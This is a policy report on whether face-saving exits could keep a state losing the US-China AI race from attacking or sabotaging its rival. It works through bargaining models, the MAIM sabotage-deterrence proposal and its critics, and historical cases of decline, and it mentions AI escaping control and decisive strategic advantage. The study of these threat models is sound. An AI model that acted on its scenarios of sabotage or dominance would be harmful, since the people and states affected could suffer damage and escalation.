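# Face-saving exits for states that fall behind in advanced AI

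## The question and the present state of the AI competition

A face-saving exit, or off-ramp, is a course of action that lets a government stop competing or threatening without more political damage than it can bear. The idea comes from past disputes between great powers over territory, colonies and missiles, and it may also apply to the competition between the United States and China to build advanced artificial intelligence. Some analysts believe that the first country to build it could dominate all the others, and that a government that expected its rival to succeed first might attack that rival, or sabotage its AI programme, while it still could. Would such a government be less tempted to do so if it could accept the setback without humiliation? No state has yet been in that position over AI, so the evidence has to come from other setbacks.

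Suppose an intelligence service in Washington or Beijing reports that the rival's AI systems now do most of the work of designing their successors. The rival is eight months ahead, and the service thinks the lead may be impossible to close within a year. The government can try to catch up by spending more, stealing more or loosening its safety rules. It can accept second place. It can sabotage the rival's programme, for example by corrupting a training run or cutting the power to a data centre. Or it can attack openly. Catching up may come too late, and open war between two nuclear powers could destroy both, so the decision depends heavily on what the government expects second place to involve. Dignified wording might persuade it to accept second place if it expects only some ended careers and a bad decade for national pride, but not if it expects to live at the mercy of a rival who can disarm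 the country at will.

### Falling behind, striking and backing down

In this report, the losing state is the one whose leaders believe that a rival is pulling ahead in advanced AI and that the gap may become permanent. The leading state is the one that is ahead, or that others believe to be ahead. A country can therefore trail for years without being a losing state if its leaders expect to catch up, and it can be a losing state because its leaders panic over a gap that does not exist.

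Public argument tends to conflate four gaps between countries: how capable their best AI models are, how much computing power (specialised chips and data centres) they have to train and run models, how far their militaries use AI, and how widely their firms, hospitals and ministries have adopted it. A country can lead on one and trail on another, partly by choice. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from a commission that advises the US Congress, contrasts American laboratories, which bet on superior hardware and the most powerful models, with a Chinese strategy of open development and rapid deployment across the economy.

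The gap in models causes the most alarm because it might become a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all others and keep doing so. A lead that a rival can copy in six months is therefore not decisive. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes how AI might produce such an advantage. AI systems already help to write the software behind the next generation of systems. If they take over more of that work, and of chip design too, each generation could speed up the development of the next, and one state's lead could grow very quickly. That state might then cancel its rival's nuclear deterrent by locating its submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by building a leak-proof missile defence. The paper also cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures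 could thwart such schemes even if a superintelligence devised them, and others who expect espionage to erase any advantage before it becomes lasting.

A state that strikes because it fears such a lead would be making a preventive attack, one that a government makes now because it expects to be weaker later. A preemptive attack answers an assault that the attacker thinks is imminent. The difference affects whether exits can work, because the preventive motive can build over months or years, leaving time to negotiate, find a scapegoat or change the national story, while preemption leaves only hours or days. Sabotage is covert or limited action, short of open war, meant to damage or delay a rival's AI programme. It is also the threat behind Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposal for rivals to deter one another from bids for AI dominance.

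Critics readily confuse an off-ramp with surrender, appeasement and reassurance. A government surrenders when it accepts its rival's terms because it has no alternative, whereas one that takes an off-ramp could fight on but decides not to. In appeasement, one state gives a threatening state something of value, such as territory or technology, in the hope that the threats will stop. In reassurance, a leading state tries to convince its rival that it will not abuse its strength. An off-ramp changes how the retreat looks to the losing government's public, its elite and other governments, and need not involve a gift or a promise. A real settlement would probably mix these, with inspections to calm fear, some shared technology, and a joint ceremony so that nobody appears to have lost. But inspections do little for a leader worried about the party congress or the next election, nor would a ceremony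 help one who fears disarmament.

### Where the United States and China stand in late 2026

The United States has the most capable AI models, with estimates of its lead ranging from a few weeks to nine months. Epoch AI, a research group, has tracked the gap with an index that combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one estimate of ability. Every model at the top of that index since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. Those figures predate the Chinese releases of 2026. In April 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had seen so far, and estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026).

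The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. In a July assessment, CAISI (2026) found it similar overall to an American model from December 2025, a lag of six months. On 16 July, the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, which soon ranked third in the world on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reflects the mood of that week, though its reporters expected newer American systems to restore some of the lead. In *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, published in the South China Morning Post, Chow (2026) wrote that the lead had seemingly gone from months to weeks. Alibaba, whose own new model was part of the story, owns the newspaper, as Chow disclosed.

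Reports of a narrowing gap continued into the autumn. On 15 September, *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, described China as rapidly catching up and quoted Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University, who called the gap "narrow and fragile". It also reported that Kimi K3 had slipped from third place to ninth, behind new models from four American companies. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, gave the smallest figure yet, a performance gap of around 3 percent after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. China Daily attributed the figure to Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the American financial company. The same analysts had earlier put the gap at 9 percent in May and 6 percent in June, after an average of 10 to 15 percent over the year before (*China narrows the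 AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, ChinaTechNews, 2026). China Daily also quoted Zhang Yaqin, a dean at Tsinghua University, who put the lag at two to three months.

By late November the reported outlook had reversed. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind, partly because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, and American companies have accused Chinese laboratories of doing it on an industrial scale.

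The American lead in computing power is far larger than its lead in models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* puts Chinese companies' share of the total computing power of the leading AI chips at just over 5 percent at the end of 2025. That share has fallen over time and is smaller than that of any one of the largest American cloud companies. An older Epoch AI count, from May 2025, gave China 15 percent of the world's AI computing clusters by performance and the United States about three-quarters. That count was based on where the clusters were located, not who owned the chips, so the two figures do not show a fall from 15 to 5 percent. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times the number in any other country. The hardware supply is vulnerable, however, because a single company in Taiwan, TSMC, makes almost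 every leading AI chip, as the same report notes.

China may be ahead in adopting AI, or at least trying harder. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* describes national programmes, including the "AI Plus" initiative, that push AI into manufacturing, health care, education and government services. Developers abroad also use Chinese models. China Daily reported that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the most-used model over 30 days to early October on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many companies' models, though traffic on one service is weak evidence about a whole economy. Military use is even harder to observe. Brookings notes that China's armed forces and security agencies have long wanted AI for attack and defence, but that interest doesn't show which country is ahead.

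### Why the measures disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of test. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek selected for its own technical report, V4 Pro looked about as good as American models two months old. CAISI fixed its list of tests in advance and included private ones that no developer could have trained on. In that comparison, V4 Pro scored 97 percent on a set of competition mathematics problems, against 100 for the strongest American model, and 44 percent against 78 on a private test of moving software from one programming language to another. An average over tests like the mathematics set gives near-parity. Results also depend on the skill being tested. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found GLM-5.2 only four months behind on narrow hacking tasks. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that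 Kimi K3, a newer model, completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, against 28.5 for the best American systems.

Gaps in scores are also hard to convert into time, because a 3 percent gap doesn't correspond to a fixed length of time and scores on a scale that stops at 100 bunch together near the top. CAISI gets around this by treating models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is a curve that turns any number into a probability. From the estimated abilities, CAISI can then estimate when American models reached the level that a Chinese model has now.

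*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous commentator scaling01 (2026), distinguishes how long ago the leader was where the laggard is now from how long the laggard will need to reach the leader's present position. Looking backward, Kimi K3 was about 1.5 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index and about five months behind on Epoch's. Looking forward, fitted trends had Chinese models matching Anthropic's Mythos Preview in March 2027, eleven months after its announcement. A government that fears permanent loss should care mostly about the forward gap, which is less certain because it is a forecast. Public rankings also cannot include models that laboratories keep to themselves, and Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview six weeks before it was announced.

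None of this means the competition is decided. Rendall and colleagues see no guarantee that the United States would win a race to superintelligence, and they doubt that China is yet committed to one. Of scaling01's two indexes, the Artificial Analysis trend has Chinese models passing American ones in late 2027, while the Epoch trend has them never catching up. A worried official in Washington could cite the first, and one in Beijing could cite the second along with the 5 percent share of chips. Rendall and colleagues argue that rivals are likely to judge the balance differently because AI, unlike planes or missiles, is hard to count. It seems quite possible for both governments to believe at the same time that they are losing.

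### The argument for face-saving exits

If one of them did come to believe it, the case for preparing an exit would rest on four premises:

1. A losing state has a motive to strike.
2. Part of the cost of accepting the loss is political.
3. Other people, or the losing government itself, can lower that part.
4. Lowering it can change the decision.

States that feared a rival's decisive advantage have started preventive wars, which gives the motive some historical support, though Rendall and colleagues also give reasons why leaders might hold back over AI. Some of the damage from falling behind is plausibly political. President Donald Trump has said, "[w]e are leading China, and all others, and will continue to do so", and Chinese leaders have tied themselves to technological self-reliance. It is much less clear how large the political damage is compared with the loss of security.

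The last premise is the demanding one, and a little arithmetic shows why. Let S be the loss of security that a government expects from second place, P the political cost of accepting it, and K the expected cost of striking, all on one scale. The government strikes if S + P is greater than K. An exit that takes an amount r off the political cost changes the decision only when

S + P > K > S + P − r.

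Since r cannot be larger than P, this requires S to be smaller than K. For example, with invented values of 40 for S, 30 for P and 60 for K, the government strikes because S + P is 70. An exit that halves P lowers the total to 55, so the government accepts second place. If S is 70 instead, the government strikes even if the exit removes the political cost entirely, and only a lower security loss or a higher cost of striking would stop it. If S + P is below K to begin with, the government would not strike even without an exit.

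Pride and security partly overlap, though the sum treats them as separate quantities. A government that backs down in public may invite further demands, so its standing gives it some protection. Governments also have a strong incentive to describe wounded pride as a threat to national survival, which makes S and P hard for outsiders to tell apart.

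## Why a state that is falling behind might attack or sabotage its rival

Two governments in a dispute can usually do better than go to war. If they can foresee roughly how a war would end, they could divide what they are disputing in the same proportions and avoid the loss of lives and money. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives several reasons why they sometimes fail to do this. One is the commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one side will later be strong enough to break it and cannot credibly promise not to. No court or police force above states can make the stronger one keep its word. Fearon pointed out that a declining state may attack even if it doesn't expect its rival to attack later, because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) shows that, in general, bargains break down this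 way when the shift of power is large and fast compared with the losses from fighting.

### A worked example

Suppose two states share a benefit worth 1 in every period, which could stand for trade, territory or influence. A benefit that arrives one period later counts for 0.9 as much, so the whole stream is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which adds up to 10. A war settles the matter for good. The winner takes all the benefits from then on, and the war costs the losing state 1 in total. (The losing state, despite its name, may win the war.)

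If it has a 0.5 chance of winning now, fighting is worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4. If it accepts its decline instead, the leading state can give it at most the whole benefit of 1 this period. From the next period on, the leading state has no reason to give it more than it could get by fighting at that point. With *p* as next period's chance of winning, accepting is therefore worth at most

1 + 0.9 × (10*p* − 1).

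Fighting now is worth 4 to the declining state. If its chance of winning will fall to 0.45, fighting next period is worth 3.5, so accepting now is worth 1 + 0.9 × 3.5 = 4.15 and peace holds. If the chance will fall to 0.1, fighting next period is worth nothing, so accepting now is worth only 1 and war follows. War becomes the better choice when next period's chance of winning is below about 0.43.

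A permanent split could leave both states better off than war. If the losing state got 0.45 per period, the split would be worth 4.5 to it, which is more than it expects from fighting. The leading state would keep 5.5, and it could expect no more than 5 from fighting, so it would gladly sign such a deal today. But the losing state can foresee that once its chance of winning has dropped to 0.1, its threat to fight will be worth nothing and the leading state can stop giving it its share.

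The speed of the decline matters more here than its size. Eight successive falls of 0.05 would also take the chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.1, but war would not be worthwhile at any step. The losses from war matter too. Even when the chance will drop to 0.1 at once, the losing state accepts if its losses from war would exceed 4. Losing face would reduce the value of accepting. Between two nuclear powers, the losses from open war could be far above 4, so anyone who expects a preventive attack over AI has to explain either why the losing state would run that risk or how it could attack with smaller losses.

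### The dispute over decisive advantage

AI could cause a collapse like the one from 0.5 to 0.1 only if a lead in models quickly became a lead in power. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, director of the non-profit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, who once ran Google, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, think this could happen. They distinguish two levels of advantage. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state overpower its rivals in most ways, but their nuclear weapons would still protect them from the worst outcomes. A "strategic monopoly" would remove that protection too and let the leading state decide its rivals' fate.

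*Superintelligence Strategy* describes how a state could gain a monopoly through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. Its example is a system that does world-class research at 100 times human speed and is then copied 10,000 times. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would fit into a year, and an eight-month lead would be worth almost seven years of ordinary progress.

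In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a RAND and University of Pennsylvania collection (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon argues that even a superintelligent system would probably not free its owner from the threat of nuclear retaliation. A disarming first strike would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse them under real conditions, so no leader could reliably estimate the odds of success. The defender can make the strike harder with decoys, random movements, systems cut off from outside networks and new means of delivery, most of which it can do without advanced AI of its own.

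Fearon also doubts that wealth would help the leader much. North Korea has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite safe from invasion. He compares conflict between great powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win. He compares conflict since then to an auction in which each side bids by running a risk of nuclear war, and the weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome. The worked example above is a wrestling match, because the winner takes everything. If Fearon is right, a losing state with a secure nuclear arsenal could still refuse demands that threatened its existence, and its prospects would never fall as low as 0.1.

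He accepts that smaller shifts are possible. A state that got advanced AI first might seize territory that matters less to its rival, and he discusses a hypothetical Chinese attempt to disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. The leading state might also gain a temporary edge by penetrating the computer systems that its opponent's forces depend on. If AI made first strikes look more promising, he expects the threatened state to rebuild its deterrent, with some added danger during the rebuilding.

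Fearon sets superintelligence aside because no one can define it properly. Rendall and colleagues answer that this is too hasty, since a threat can be hard to conceive of and still be likely, as viruses were before modern medicine. They compare people speculating about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Their reply somewhat weakens any argument based on a list of specific countermeasures, because the list can only cover methods that humans have thought of. It does less to weaken the point about rehearsal, because a cleverer planner still cannot test the plan. Even so, the losing state has to worry that its rival will trust an untested plan.

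Other doubts concern whether a lead would be sudden or lasting. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, note that capabilities may never jump suddenly, and that China could probably steal an American model, which would keep it close behind even if its own industry fell back. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields. Discoveries would still have to be validated and new weapons manufactured, so many advantages would take years to matter. The weaker state would then fall behind gradually, as in the example with eight small falls, none of which makes war worthwhile. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) offers a framework for judging whether the economic gains from an early lead would be temporary or would reinforce themselves and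 become dominance.

A state that is falling behind acts on what it believes about the danger, and it may be wrong. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist who wrote another chapter of the Kreps and colleagues volume, argues that leaders' expectations about AI matter more for stability than its actual rate of progress. The evidence on Chinese beliefs is mixed. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Washington think tank IAPS, assumes that China has capable spies and will follow American progress closely, so China's view of the danger should be roughly accurate. But the paper also notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Mazarr cites reports that Chinese experts do not expect a profound disadvantage soon and consider adoption as important as raw capability. These beliefs are reassuring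 for now, but one alarming intelligence report could change them.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues proposed MAIM in March 2025 on the assumption that those beliefs will change. In their account, a rival that rushes to build superintelligence could use it to dominate other states, or could lose control of it and endanger everyone, including itself. Other states would therefore rather disable the project than wait for the outcome, and a government that expects this response has much less reason to start one.

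Hendrycks and colleagues believe this situation already exists, because frontier AI depends on huge data centres that are easy to find and hard to protect. Putting them deep underground could make construction take three to five times as long and raise total costs to several hundred billion dollars, and spies and hackers could still get in. The possible responses escalate from espionage through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres to wider hostilities. They think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary.

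They compare MAIM to mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate in which neither side can attack without suffering annihilation in return. The superpowers had to maintain that stalemate deliberately, for instance with the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences, and MAIM would also need upkeep. The authors want governments to:

- make clear to one another which actions would provoke which responses;
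- keep advanced chips away from reckless regimes and extremists;
- build data centres far from cities, so that an attack on one would kill fewer people;
- avoid fortifying AI projects in ways that look like preparation for a bid for dominance;
- accept inspections that separate dangerous projects from ordinary commercial services.

AI systems might eventually carry out the inspections and report only whether a facility was complying, which would protect its secrets. The authors don't expect the standoff to last for decades, but they hope it would hold long enough to give both sides a reason to accept verification.

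MAIM is meant to restrain the leader, but it would also affect how the losing state sees its position. A government that trusts its ability to stop a rival's project at the last moment has less reason to attack early, since it can wait to see whether the project becomes dangerous. If that ability is fading, or if nobody can tell when the last moment has come, waiting is risky because the government may miss its chance to stop the project.

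### Objections and replies

In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND questioned whether Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter each other by threatening to sabotage AI programmes, would be credible or stable. As Mazarr restates their case, the threat isn't credible because neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Intelligence about the rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, and no obvious threshold marks the time to act. A state that reached superintelligence before it was attacked could also prevent the attack. They feared that each side would watch the other with near-paranoia, producing "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". They also argued that a state might as well continue its AI programme,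 because the worst MAIM threatens is the loss of that programme, which the state would also lose by giving it up voluntarily.

Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear attack crosses a clear line, everyone can see it coming, the victim knows who launched it, and all sides understand how the standoff works. Wildeford and Delaney find that MAIM lacks all four of these features. The victim's nuclear weapons will also survive the attack and get through in reply, and nuclear weapons stay under their owners' control. Wildeford and Delaney consider it doubtful that the same is true of the means of attack under MAIM. An AI project can move towards superintelligence in steps so small that no single one seems worth a war. They also ask whether a state would dare to carry out its threat. The American nuclear posture review of 2018 said that the United States might answer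 a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might decide that they would rather risk American domination than nuclear retaliation.

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025) gives the fullest account of why it is hard to see what a rival is doing. Chips and data centres are the easiest things for a spy agency to count, but better algorithms or training methods can matter as much and leave little physical evidence. DeepSeek's R1 model, which needed much less infrastructure than its American rivals, surprised senior American policymakers in January 2025. A breakthrough may also come too fast to detect, and the work may take place in many laboratories at once. Spying could worsen relations, because agents who monitor a rival's progress can also steal its technology.

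Arnold describes two ways a state could misjudge its rival's progress in AI. In one, the United States sees China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistakes this for a push to build superintelligence and sabotages a harmless project. In the other, American agencies miss a new kind of model and China wins the race. If a government thinks the second mistake would be fatal and the first only dangerous, it will lean towards attacking on weak evidence. Its rival can work this out and may attack first.

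Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that many of these complaints are about the race itself. Poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would make any contest for superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and MAIM's inspections and agreed responses would at least reduce the confusion. They also reject the comparison with nuclear retaliation. MAIM depends on disabling a project before it succeeds, so the saboteur does not need weapons that survive a first strike, and the threat can deter even if the victim never learns who was responsible.

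Hendrycks and Khoja respond to the lack of a clear line by naming the intelligence recursion as a suitable trigger, but they also argue that exact lines are unnecessary. For example, American generals have indicated that a very destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threshold. David Abecassis, another critic, had objected that a recursion might take only days or weeks, but Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months or years. If a determined state raced ahead regardless, they say, escalating sabotage would slow it down and reveal its intentions.

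The reply is most convincing when it compares MAIM with a world without it, which would contain the same fears and probably fewer inspections. It is less convincing about the risk to the saboteur. Hendrycks and Khoja use America's nuclear threat against cyberattackers to show that vague warnings can work, but Wildeford and Delaney expect that same threat to stop China from carrying out MAIM. If the American warning works, it also deters sabotage of American AI, at least the kind that does great damage. The point at which recursion begins is also hard to identify. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI coding agents already play a crucial part in AI engineering, so a spy agency would have to judge when the agents' share of the work had gone from large to complete.

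Hendrycks and colleagues want data centres to stay vulnerable, while Mazarr wants governments to disperse, hide and harden them so that no attacker could expect to succeed. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), like Mazarr, favours resilience over winning the race or slowing it. Strong defences should discourage attack once they exist, but while they are being built, the losing state can see its last chance to interfere disappearing. In the worked example, a fast change of that kind causes the war. Both sides would avoid much of this danger if they built their defences before either felt threatened.

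### Estimates of the risk of attack

The most direct assessment comes from Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper. They write about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks. They ask what would follow politically if progress towards it continued, and leave the technical forecasts to others. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes the four variables in their framework:

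1. the kind of shift in power that leaders expect;
2. how well different preventive strategies would work;
3. what those strategies would cost;
4. how inevitable conflict with the rival seems, including coercive demands once it is stronger.

The first three correspond to terms in the worked example. The fourth adds the rival's intentions, which the example leaves out by assuming that a stronger state will always take whatever it can. A losing state may fear a friendly leader much less than a hostile one. According to the passages that Clark quotes, the pressure is greatest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, and especially when they also expect rapid change and a lasting reward for getting there first. Clark concludes that teaching politicians how powerful AI might become could make them more likely to attack. Slow adoption would make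 an attack less likely, because a country that is behind would feel it had time to catch up.

Burdette and Demelash worked through three scenarios in which these pressures might lead to war. They concluded that the probability of war is low, but higher for a state trying to preserve a monopoly on AGI than for one trying to prevent a monopoly. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion about preventive attacks. These are judgments based on a framework, since no such war or attack has happened from which to measure a frequency.

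The comparison matters for face-saving exits because it suggests that the leader may be the more likely attacker. A state that already has AGI may attack a close rival to keep it from catching up. It might also have better means of attack and less to fear from retaliation, though that is only a plausible explanation for the finding. Its government has suffered no setback, so an exit that helps a losing state accept defeat would not directly restrain it. The exit might still help indirectly if the losing state stopped racing and the leader could verify that it had.

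Rendall and colleagues also give reasons to expect restraint. Policymakers have no experience of superintelligence and are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and bombing data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power for doing something that looks harmless. They still don't rule out an attack. The United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a government might do so again if it could plainly see its rival's AI improving itself at explosive speed. A dispute over Taiwan could also escalate to war more easily because so much of the world's advanced chip supply depends on the island.

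The first of these reasons for restraint is fragile. Leaders who think superintelligence is science fiction won't attack to stop it, but they won't race for it either. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the United States would race for superintelligence if it believed that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage and that states put their own survival first. If both beliefs are true, a rival that is about to lose has a strong reason to intervene, so the case for racing also implies that racing is dangerous. The argument doesn't apply to a government that races for more modest reasons, such as economic growth, but that government would have to persuade its rival that those were its real reasons.

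China may also prefer to come second for a while. Mueller suggests in his chapter that Beijing could let American companies do the expensive pioneering, then copy the results and put them to better use. That plan would require espionage, and sabotage would be counterproductive. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI that a private American company had built.

### Why sabotage is more likely than war

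Game theory gives one reason to expect covert hostility even when war seems unlikely. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) first models the competition as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by acting against the other, but both end up worse off than if neither had. To illustrate with invented payoffs, suppose the United States and China each get 3 if neither sabotages the other's projects and 1 if both do. If only one commits sabotage, it gets 4 and the victim gets 0. Each country does better by committing sabotage, whether or not the other does, so both get 1 instead of 3.

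In Root's version, cooperation likewise yields the most economic growth, but mutual sabotage is the equilibrium. "Wonder weapons", repeated play and the option of a preemptive strike each make matters worse when added to the model. The effect of repetition is a little surprising, since players who will meet again can often sustain cooperation by threatening to punish cheating. That threat might fail here if one side expects a breakthrough to end the game before it can be punished. Root finds more hope when he adds risks that the two countries share, such as misuse by third parties or AI that escapes control, which could give them reason to cooperate on nonproliferation. The equilibrium also depends on the payoffs. If sabotage brought serious retaliation or did little to slow the victim, leaving the rival alone could become the better choice.

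Sabotage is more tempting than war. It can be small, a government can stop after one attempt, and it doesn't require mobilising an army or persuading the public. As Hendrycks and Khoja note, spying on rivals and preparing to disrupt their technology is already the job of intelligence agencies and cyber commands, even when little is at stake. An AI project can also fail for innocent reasons, so the victim may not know it was attacked. Mueller points out that this undermines both of the usual ways to deter an attacker. The victim can't threaten to punish an attacker it can't identify, and good defences discourage only those for whom an attempt takes serious effort or risk. If trying involves almost no effort or risk, a small chance of success may be enough.

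In the previous section's example, a government lost 70 in all by accepting second place and 60 by attacking openly, so an exit that reduced the 70 to 55 kept the peace. Suppose the government can also try sabotage, which brings a loss of 25 but has an even chance of averting the whole loss from second place. Sabotage is worth trying whenever the loss from second place exceeds 50, because half of that loss is then more than 25. With the same exit, the government would not attack but would still have reason to try sabotage. To prevent both, the exit would have to reduce the political loss by more than 20, rather than the 10 it must exceed to prevent an attack alone.

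Sabotage also has drawbacks. The penalty of 25 would have to include the risk that the victim identifies the attacker, or blames the wrong country, and retaliates in ways nobody planned. A small operation is also less likely to change the outcome. If the losing state mainly wants to close the gap, stealing a model may serve it better than damaging one. Sabotage short of open war would usually delay the rival without ending the competition. A government that delayed its rival by three months would face the same choice again three months later, against a rival that was better guarded and perhaps angrier.

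## What declining great powers have done

Most declining great powers since 1870 have not fought, although the commitment problem gives a declining state a reason to. Paul MacDonald and Joseph Parent's *Graceful Decline?* (2011) found that these states usually retrenched, meaning they deliberately cut the cost of their foreign policy, for example by bringing troops home, spending less on arms or leaving more of the work to allies.

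### How often decline has led to war

MacDonald and Parent counted a great power as in acute relative decline if it dropped a place in the ranking by share of world economic output for at least five years. They found 18 cases. *Resurrecting Retrenchment*, their own summary of the study for the Belfer Center, reports that 11 to 15 of these states retrenched (61 to 83 percent). War broke out close to the change of rank in one to four cases (6 to 22 percent). Over five years, military spending grew by an average of 2.2 percent in declining states and 8.4 percent in the others. Declining states were also 26 percent less likely than the average great power to start a dispute with another country.

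Six of the 15 states that retrenched later recovered their old rank, and none of the three that didn't retrench did. This is weak evidence that retrenchment helps, because the second group is so small. Even if retrenching made no difference, all six recoveries would fall among the 15 about 27 percent of the time.

More surprisingly, MacDonald and Parent found that the faster a state fell, the more it cut its commitments and avoided disputes. In the previous section's worked example, by contrast, a sudden fall in power led to war and a gradual one did not. They argue in their later book, *Twilight of the Titans*, that deep declines usually come from social and economic weaknesses, which winning a war would not repair. The rising state also has reasons to wait, since a war could wreck the growth that is making it stronger, and its growth may stall anyway.

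Philip Zelikow's 2019 book review, *Decline or Renewal?*, describes how Russia recovered through retrenchment after military defeat and revolution in 1904–05. It gave up some of its ambitions in East Asia, settled an old rivalry with Britain and strengthened its alliance with France. By 1912 its recovery had astonished Europe. Russia then began a large arms programme and took a harder line in the Balkans, which alarmed Germany. Rivals therefore have to allow for the possibility that a state that accepts a setback is gathering strength for another attempt.

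### Why Copeland expects more wars

In *The Origins of Major War*, Dale Copeland blames major wars on dominant military powers that fear a steep decline. He argues that a state in deep decline that will almost certainly be attacked later has its best chance of survival if it fights early. He thinks concessions tend to fail because of the commitment problem, meaning that a rising state cannot credibly promise to keep the peace once it is stronger.

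In Copeland's theory, the government of a declining state may start a war, provoke a crisis, rely on deterrence, do nothing or try to accommodate its rival. It chooses by considering how strong the state is now, how far it will fall without action and how certain that fall is. It also considers whether tough action could stop the decline, whether such action might cause a war by accident, and how likely the rival is to attack once it is stronger.

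Copeland and MacDonald and Parent can both be largely right because they start from different cases. Copeland draws on the crises of the twentieth century and on major wars as far back as ancient Greece, whereas MacDonald and Parent start from declines and ask what followed. Decline can be a common cause of major war but a poor predictor of it if most declining powers avoid war. Suppose 100 great powers declined, decline led 10 of them into separate major wars, and two other major wars had different causes. Someone who studied the wars would find decline behind 10 of the 12, while someone who studied the declines would find war in only 10 of the 100.

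The two accounts also differ in the depth of decline they consider. A state that drops one place in an economic ranking may lose very little, while Copeland is concerned with states that expect to end up at a rival's mercy. The accounts are closest on whether force could reverse the decline. Copeland makes that possibility one of the conditions for war, and MacDonald and Parent think states in deep decline seldom meet it.

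Zelikow objects that economic output is a poor guide to whether leaders believe they are declining. It misses Germany's fear of Russian growth in 1914, which helped to turn that summer's crisis into a war, although Zelikow does not think the German chancellor was planning a preventive war when the crisis began. It also misses the relative power China lost through the Great Leap Forward, during which it became more aggressive, and the Cultural Revolution, after which it sought better relations with the United States. Zelikow would have preferred a list of the times when great powers seriously debated their own decline. He expects that such a list might be three times as long as MacDonald and Parent's and would still support their main argument.

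The next two cases also fall outside their definition. The American economy was already far larger than Japan's in 1941, and it was not about to fall behind China's in 1964. In both cases, leaders feared a change in military power.

### Japan in 1941

In December 1941, Japan attacked the United States, which had about ten times its industrial capacity. *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (Jeffrey Record, 2009) traces the decision to Japanese pride and to American measures that threatened to destroy Japan's economy. Japan had been fighting in China since 1937 and had allied with Germany and Italy in 1940. In July 1941, its troops occupied southern Indochina, from which they could reach the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia.

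President Franklin Roosevelt responded by freezing Japanese assets in the United States. He meant to keep some oil flowing, because he thought a complete embargo would push Japan into attacking the Indies. But the officials who issued the permits refused every Japanese request, and when Roosevelt discovered this, he let the embargo stand. Japan imported 90 percent of its oil, at least three-quarters of it from the United States. It had enough stored for 18 to 24 months of normal use, and less if it went to war.

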